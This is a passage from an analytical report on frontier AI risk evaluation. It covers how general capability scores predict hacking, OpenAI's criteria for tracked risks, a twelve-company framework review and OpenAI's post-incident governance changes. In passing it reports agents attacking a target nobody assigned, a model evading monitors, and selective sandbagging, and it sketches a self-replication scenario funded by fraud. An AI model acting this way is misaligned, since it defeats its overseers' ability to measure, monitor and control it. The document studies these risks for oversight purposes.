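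Someone who used the index to forecast hacking would have been wrong. With the index rising 14 points a year, a doubling time of eight months means one doubling for every 9.3 points, while a doubling time of 4.7 months means one for every 5.5. The two new models were ahead of even the faster trend. The comparison probably exaggerates the change, because the November estimate may rest partly on models from before September 2024, when the index was rising more slowly.

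Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so those tasks cannot measure how far ahead it was. AISI also said it was unclear whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Programming skill may also predict hacking ability better than the general index does. AISI calculates from METR's results that the time horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, which is close to AISI's own figure for hacking. Programming skill would probably predict skill in biology less well than the index does, so a developer that replaced the index with a set of narrower measures would come close to testing each danger separately.

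Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found uneven progress. Since the arrival of reasoning models, progress had sped up on three measures (the general index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score) but not on a fourth, based on a benchmark called WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their training on such conditions. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a computer can check the answers. Finding a software flaw is similar, because running the program shows whether it breaks. Checking whether someone has grown a virus takes a laboratory and weeks of work, so there is less reason to expect ability at that task to follow the same trend.

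### A cheap reading that starts costly tests

A compromise is to use a cheap general measure to decide when to begin expensive specific tests, much as Heim and Koessler would use compute. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the best. Under the template, a company may treat its models as safe from catastrophic risk while three conditions hold:

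- the models score below set levels on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming
- they score well below leading models and human experts on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research
- the company has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data

If any of these conditions fails, the company must start full tests for dangerous capabilities and adopt safeguards that match the results. It repeats the tests at least every six months, and also for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. METR leaves the scores blank for companies to fill in, but suggests setting them below those of the best models of early 2024.

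*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that follows a similar sequence. The developer starts with public benchmarks for biology and hacking, then moves to in-depth tests, such as whether a model can attack secured targets in a safe environment. The review gives the framework 10% for numerical thresholds because it doesn't state which test scores would trigger safeguards. Without such numbers, a company can wait until it sees a result to decide whether it is worrying.

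How well the first stage works depends on the correlation between general ability and hacking ability. Take 1,000 models, and again suppose that those more than one standard deviation above average in hacking, about 159 of them, are dangerous. If the developers fully tested only models of above-average general ability, they would do half as many full tests. They would miss about one dangerous model at a correlation of 0.9 and about 13 at 0.7. Lowering the trigger would reduce the number missed but require testing more models.

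These figures assume that hacking skill is scattered evenly around the prediction. A model trained specifically for one dangerous skill would break that assumption, because its general score might be ordinary. METR's second and third conditions cover this case, which makes the template considerably safer than a general trigger alone.

The first stage saves much less work for companies at the frontier, since their models passed the levels METR suggests long ago. On Epoch's index, GPT-4 Turbo set a record of 127.6 in April 2024. By August 2025, gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, scored 136.8. A trigger set below the best models of early 2024 would now apply to many small developers too. Raising the trigger is reasonable only if full tests have shown that models between the old and new levels lack the dangerous skills. It would not be enough for those models to be far behind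 the current leaders, because a model that can help with a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out.

A general ability score is also useful after the specific tests, because a mismatch could reveal a model that held back on them. Grey and Segerie note that researchers have made models underperform selectively on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on general benchmarks. Suppose a model's general ability is one standard deviation above average. At a correlation of 0.9, its hacking score should be about 0.9 standard deviations above average, and almost certainly above average. A score 0.5 standard deviations below average would miss the prediction by more than three times the typical error. The developer may have removed hacking material from the training data, or the testers may have elicited the model's abilities poorly, but the testers should also check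 whether the model held back. This comparison won't detect a model that underperforms on both kinds of test.

### Data that would settle the question

The most useful study would test many recent models on a general index and on several dangerous capabilities, with the same token budget and elicitation effort for each model. It should compare models released within a few months of each other, so that overall progress doesn't inflate the correlations. It would also need a large sample, because with 20 models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, which is too wide to help much in choosing a policy. With 100 models, the interval runs from 0.34 to 0.63.

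Researchers could then use Zhu's method of predicting scores that the statistical model has not seen. They should withhold all the hacking tests at once and predict them only from benchmarks unrelated to hacking, because scores on one hacking test help to predict scores on another. Zhu describes withholding a whole group of related benchmarks as a sharper test but did not run it. The researchers should also report the largest errors, especially for models that turned out more dangerous than predicted, because a regulator most needs to find those models. The average error can look small even if one model in 50 scores far above its prediction.

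Forecasts made in advance would be more convincing than correlations calculated afterwards. Before testing a new model, AISI could publish a forecast of its hacking horizon based on its general score, and then publish the result. If the results for the next ten models fell evenly above and below the forecasts and within, say, a factor of two, most developers could test for hacking less often. If the results were consistently above the forecasts, as GPT-5.5's would have been, the general index would warn of this danger too late.

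Epoch AI suggests testing whether the link is deep or contingent by giving models an unusual benchmark and seeing whether the scores still follow general ability. Outsiders can't easily do this, because they don't know what the models saw in training and so can't tell what would be unusual. A developer could run a more direct experiment by training two copies of the same small model and giving one of them extra practice at hacking. If that copy became much better at hacking but its general score barely moved, the general score could not reveal deliberate specialisation. The developer would then need a separate test for hacking, however closely hacking ability and general scores correlate across ordinary models.

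## How monitoring targets are chosen and dropped

If general ability is only a rough guide to particular dangers, evaluators need separate tests for at least some of them. So far developers have mostly decided for themselves which dangers to test, with little explanation. But OpenAI has published its rule for choosing, so outsiders can check whether a given danger qualifies.

### OpenAI's five criteria

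The rule is in the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if it creates a risk that meets five criteria, which draw partly on an earlier framework by Meta:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model leads to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
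- Net new: nobody could already cause the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers, using tools such as those available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

A capability that meets all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category. OpenAI writes a threat model for it, sets High and Critical levels, tests each new frontier model before deployment, and prepares safeguards. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

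A capability that could contribute to severe harm but doesn't meet every criterion for tracking can become a Research Category, which has no levels. OpenAI promises to work on threat models and tests for these categories and lists a possible response to each.

| Research Category | What it covers | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked area |
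| Sandbagging | Performing differently in tests than in real conditions | Better elicitation, or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers or sabotaging controls | Safeguards that withstand it, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked area |
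| Nuclear and radiological | Helping someone create such a threat | Stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government |

Two of these responses apply only if the model has reached High or Critical in a tracked area, so a model that was very good at undermining its safeguards but below High in all three areas would not trigger the listed response.

In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI split up the earlier "model autonomy" category. It kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category but demoted long-range autonomy and replication to the research list, along with nuclear and radiological threats. It also removed persuasion from the framework.

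### Cyberattack and replication compared

OpenAI's definitions make it possible to assess two dangers against each criterion, though OpenAI hasn't published such an assessment of either. In the first, a gang uses a model to shut down the computers of hundreds of hospitals and factories. In the second, a model copies its weights to rented computers, pays for them through fraud, and makes new copies faster than people can delete the old ones.

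Both are plausible in OpenAI's sense. Nobody has seen a model complete the whole replication scenario, but the criterion requires only that someone can identify a pathway.

The attack on hospitals and factories could clearly be severe. The case for replication is less clear, because OpenAI's definition covers only severe harm done without capabilities from the Tracked Categories, such as advanced hacking and biological or chemical weapons. If 100,000 copies each stole $1,000 a day through ordinary fraud, they would take $100 million a day and need about five and a half years to reach $200 billion. They could reach that total sooner by making more copies of themselves, but this threat model needs more assumptions.

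Criminals attacked hospitals long before 2021, so the cyberattack is net new only because the criterion also counts a new scale, cost or type of attacker. A small gang that could do what used to take a large expert team would qualify. Replication qualifies more easily because computer worms, which have copied themselves for decades, couldn't earn money or change their plans to avoid removal.

The harm to hospitals would be immediate. Fraud by a replicating model would build up slowly, so replication would have to qualify as irremediable instead. It might qualify if nobody could find all the copies, but each copy would need powerful chips, which are easier to locate than an ordinary infected laptop.

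Hacking and self-replication differ most clearly in how well evaluators can measure the danger. Evaluators can test hacking skill on planted flaws, simulated networks and real software. They can also test individual steps of replication, such as copying files to another machine or renting a server. But the harm from replication depends on whether the copies could survive for months while companies and police tried to remove them, and nobody could responsibly test that on the real internet. Tests of the individual steps therefore don't closely track the harm.

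OpenAI's explanation is compatible with this. The company describes the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy as "not yet sufficiently mature". Without a good threat model, evaluators can't tell which tests would measure the harm, or whether the harm would be severe and irremediable. Measurability may therefore not be the only criterion that replication fails to meet.

Nuclear risks are hard to measure for a different reason. Much of the knowledge needed to build a weapon is classified, so OpenAI can't fully study the danger by itself. The company thinks nuclear risks are probably much more severe than radiological ones, and their move to the research list is a poor guide to how serious they are.

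OpenAI seems to have applied the measurability criterion less strictly to self-improvement than to replication. It justified tracking self-improvement separately by saying that the risk is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and that it needs its own tests. But METR's 11-week review of Anthropic could only narrow the estimated speedup in research to a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If a measurement that uncertain is good enough for self-improvement, OpenAI could perhaps have kept a provisional threshold for replication too.

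### The dispute over measurability

Requiring that dangers be measurable favours those that researchers already understand. A new danger gets no threshold until someone works out how to test for it, and by then models may already pose it. Mowshowitz argues that a company has to track risks long before they become problems.

Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI removed "unknown unknowns" from its framework. The 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, included a dedicated workstream for finding and adding new categories of risk. As he describes the 2025 version, OpenAI revises the framework once a new danger becomes known. He thinks this defeats the purpose of the old category, which was to prepare for dangers before anyone had identified them. A company can assign people to look for unidentified dangers even though it can't set thresholds for them.

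The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports his argument. OpenAI's agents carried out a long cyberattack on a target nobody had told them to attack, which comes close to the definition of long-range autonomy, a Research Category without a threshold. The agents had some human direction, since OpenAI had given them hacking tasks. But a High rating in cybersecurity did not indicate whether they would choose their own targets.

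The main reply to Mowshowitz is that a company can't be held to a threshold that nobody can measure. Suppose OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that could survive on the internet for a month while people tried to remove it. Without a test, OpenAI could announce after every training run that it had seen no evidence of this ability, and outsiders couldn't prove otherwise. According to its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule this out. If OpenAI applied that rule to replication, it might have to stop work on nearly every advanced model, and it would probably abandon the rule.

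The same document shows that rough levels are possible. It has three tiers for loss of control, although OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best human experts on most complex projects and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. One Tier 3 ability, acquiring resources and expanding despite active countermeasures, is close to replication.

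These tiers are imprecise, but they give outsiders something to argue about. For example, Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to, so an evaluator could ask how often it would have to evade them to count as doing so "reliably". Without a tier, it would be harder to ask OpenAI for an answer.

A company can also require safeguards without first measuring a particular danger. In August, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring could catch an early attempt at replication even though replication has no threshold. The rule is probably the best answer to the dispute for now, as long as the monitoring can recognise behaviour nobody has tested for.

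### Assumptions that come with a target

The choice of targets also depends on assumptions about dangers left off the list. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations.

A developer that tracks hacking but not replication might assume that any model able to replicate would first reach High in cybersecurity. Once the developer states this assumption, others can look for exceptions. For example, a model could use a careless employee's password to copy its weights and then rent servers with a stolen credit card, without finding any software flaws. If evaluators found a model that could do this in a simulation but scored below High in cybersecurity, the developer would have to drop the assumption and test for replication separately.

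### What twelve companies' frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review by SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Reviewers gave each company between 0% (no mention) and 100% on each criterion, and two other researchers checked the initial scores for consistency. The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

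| | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole framework | 8% (Cohere) | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 7% (Cohere, Microsoft, Naver) | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |

Nine of the companies monitor two to four areas, usually drawn from cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi company G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they left out. The reviewers credit OpenAI and Meta with publishing criteria for inclusion but criticise both for not explaining which criteria the excluded areas fail.

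Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear risks, autonomy, and self-replication because it considers the research on them methodologically immature. OpenAI's reasoning about replication is similar, but OpenAI, unlike Cohere, committed to improving the research.

The twelve companies scored lowest on finding new kinds of risk, with none above 10%. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions testing for emerging ones. None of the companies describes a process for finding kinds of risk that its list leaves out.

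The reviewers scored only what the frameworks promise, so the scores don't reflect good private practices or broken promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The reviewers also checked whether a company had thresholds but not whether these were low enough to be useful. The review discloses that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall. The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its policy.

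Reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether to score a passage 25% or 50%, so small differences between companies' scores mean little. The near-zero scores for finding new risks are more reliable, because it is easier to check that a document describes no process for finding them than to grade a process it does describe.

The review also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, omitted them. According to the reviewers, Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. Without an explanation from xAI, outsiders can't tell whether it removed the thresholds for this reason.

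### Other ways to choose

A developer can start from a catastrophe and work back to the capabilities that would make it possible. Meta's framework does this, and it received the review's highest score for risk modelling, 41%. One outcome it covers is the automated takeover of a fully patched company network protected by multi-factor authentication. Meta describes how such an attack could happen and lists the capabilities it would require.

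Working backwards from a catastrophe can reveal targets that a list of capabilities misses. To replicate itself, for example, a model would have to get its weights out, find computers to run on, pay for them and avoid discovery. Ordinary hacking tests might not cover payment, so evaluators could add a test of whether a model can open a bank account under a false identity. But someone has to imagine the catastrophe first. The review also found that no company publishes the probability or severity of its scenarios, so readers can't see why some took priority over others.

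Surveys of experts can bring in more people's ideas, but the result depends on whom the organisers invite and how they combine the answers. Suppose 37 of 40 experts give a danger a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other three, all specialists, give it 50%. The mean is 4.7%, but the median is only 1%, so organisers who use the median might drop the danger from the list. Organisers looking for neglected dangers should therefore examine the strongest minority opinions, perhaps by asking the three specialists for their threat model. OpenAI consults outside experts when it chooses what to track, but its leadership makes the final decision.

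Companies are less free to drop a target when the law lists it. EU rules required OpenAI to cover manipulation after it had dropped persuasion. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also covers less severe harm than its Preparedness Framework, including a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The 100,000 fraudulent copies would reach the $1 billion threshold in ten days if regulators counted their thefts as one incident.

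But a legal list can't make a danger measurable, and the law has not yet produced a threshold for manipulation at OpenAI.

Incidents and near misses can reveal dangers that nobody thought to list. One example is the message board that a team at OpenAI noticed in late May 2026. If the company had been required to create a provisional category for any event outside the existing ones, it would have had to start monitoring communication between agents about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Staff would also have needed to report what they saw to someone with the authority to add the category.

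OpenAI has a weaker version of such a rule. It promises to reassess its Frontier Governance Framework at least once a year, and incidents anywhere in the industry are among the factors it considers. A yearly review would probably have been too late in this case. Learning from incidents is also a poor way to find dangers that could be catastrophic the first time they occur, so near misses can add to a list of monitoring targets based on threat models but shouldn't replace it.

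### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI appears not to have published the new Preparedness Framework it promised in August 2026. On 18 August, it said only that it would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one, but news reports, including Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), described this as a rewrite. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) added that the company considered the original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously.

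Two weeks later OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating. The announcement, *Path to Astra*, links to the April 2025 version of its framework. In that version OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it seems not to have done so.

OpenAI has since changed its practice. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk, as used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

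By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as one of its new processes. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research systems. OpenAI's 2025 framework required full safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level.

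These changes also affect which properties OpenAI monitors. It now requires evidence of good behaviour throughout training, so the decision to continue depends partly on the model's propensities. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are still formally Research Categories, but a model that did either could now fail a review.

Safety cases could also partly address the complaint that some dangers have no thresholds. Under a list of thresholds, a developer can continue unless a test shows that a model has crossed one. With a safety case, the developer must argue that training is safe, and a reviewer can reject the argument for ignoring replication. This works only if the reviewer is independent enough to reject the developer's argument. According to OpenAI's November post, its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI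 Foundation's board may oversee them.

### Who decides, and what they might leave out

Developers know the most about their models and can change their lists of targets quickly, but they also pay for the safeguards that a new target requires, so they have a reason to leave out dangers that would delay a profitable product. The law can strengthen this incentive. The SaferAI review notes that California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, so a company may reduce its legal risk by promising less.

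Inside OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and makes recommendations, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects, and a board committee oversees the process. Constantin reports that in July 2026 OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team, which had owned the framework, and described the move as streamlining before a possible stock market listing. Other staff can run the tests, but it is less clear whose job it is to argue for a new category.

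Regulators don't lose sales when they add a danger to the list, but they may leave out dangers that are hard to define in law or whose regulation would burden local companies. Their lists also take years to change. Regulators can also act after an incident. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A prosecutor has an incentive to count incidents broadly, the opposite of a company's incentive.

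Outside evaluators have less to lose from finding a problem, but they tend to look for what they have methods and access to test. ITPro lists the first assignments for the four organisations that OpenAI has given deep access:

| Evaluator | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
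| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after post-training |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

All four assignments concern alignment or monitoring, which makes sense after the summer's incidents, but none covers biological weapons or persuasion. Transluce comes closest to looking for missing targets, though only within alignment. An evaluator could cover more of the missing targets if its contract let it choose some of its own topics and publish the results without the developer's approval.

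Outsiders can better judge the removal of a monitoring target if they know the reason for it. OpenAI has promised to publish a log of material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days, with a justification for each. The same rule would be most useful for the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI (2026) still describes it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.
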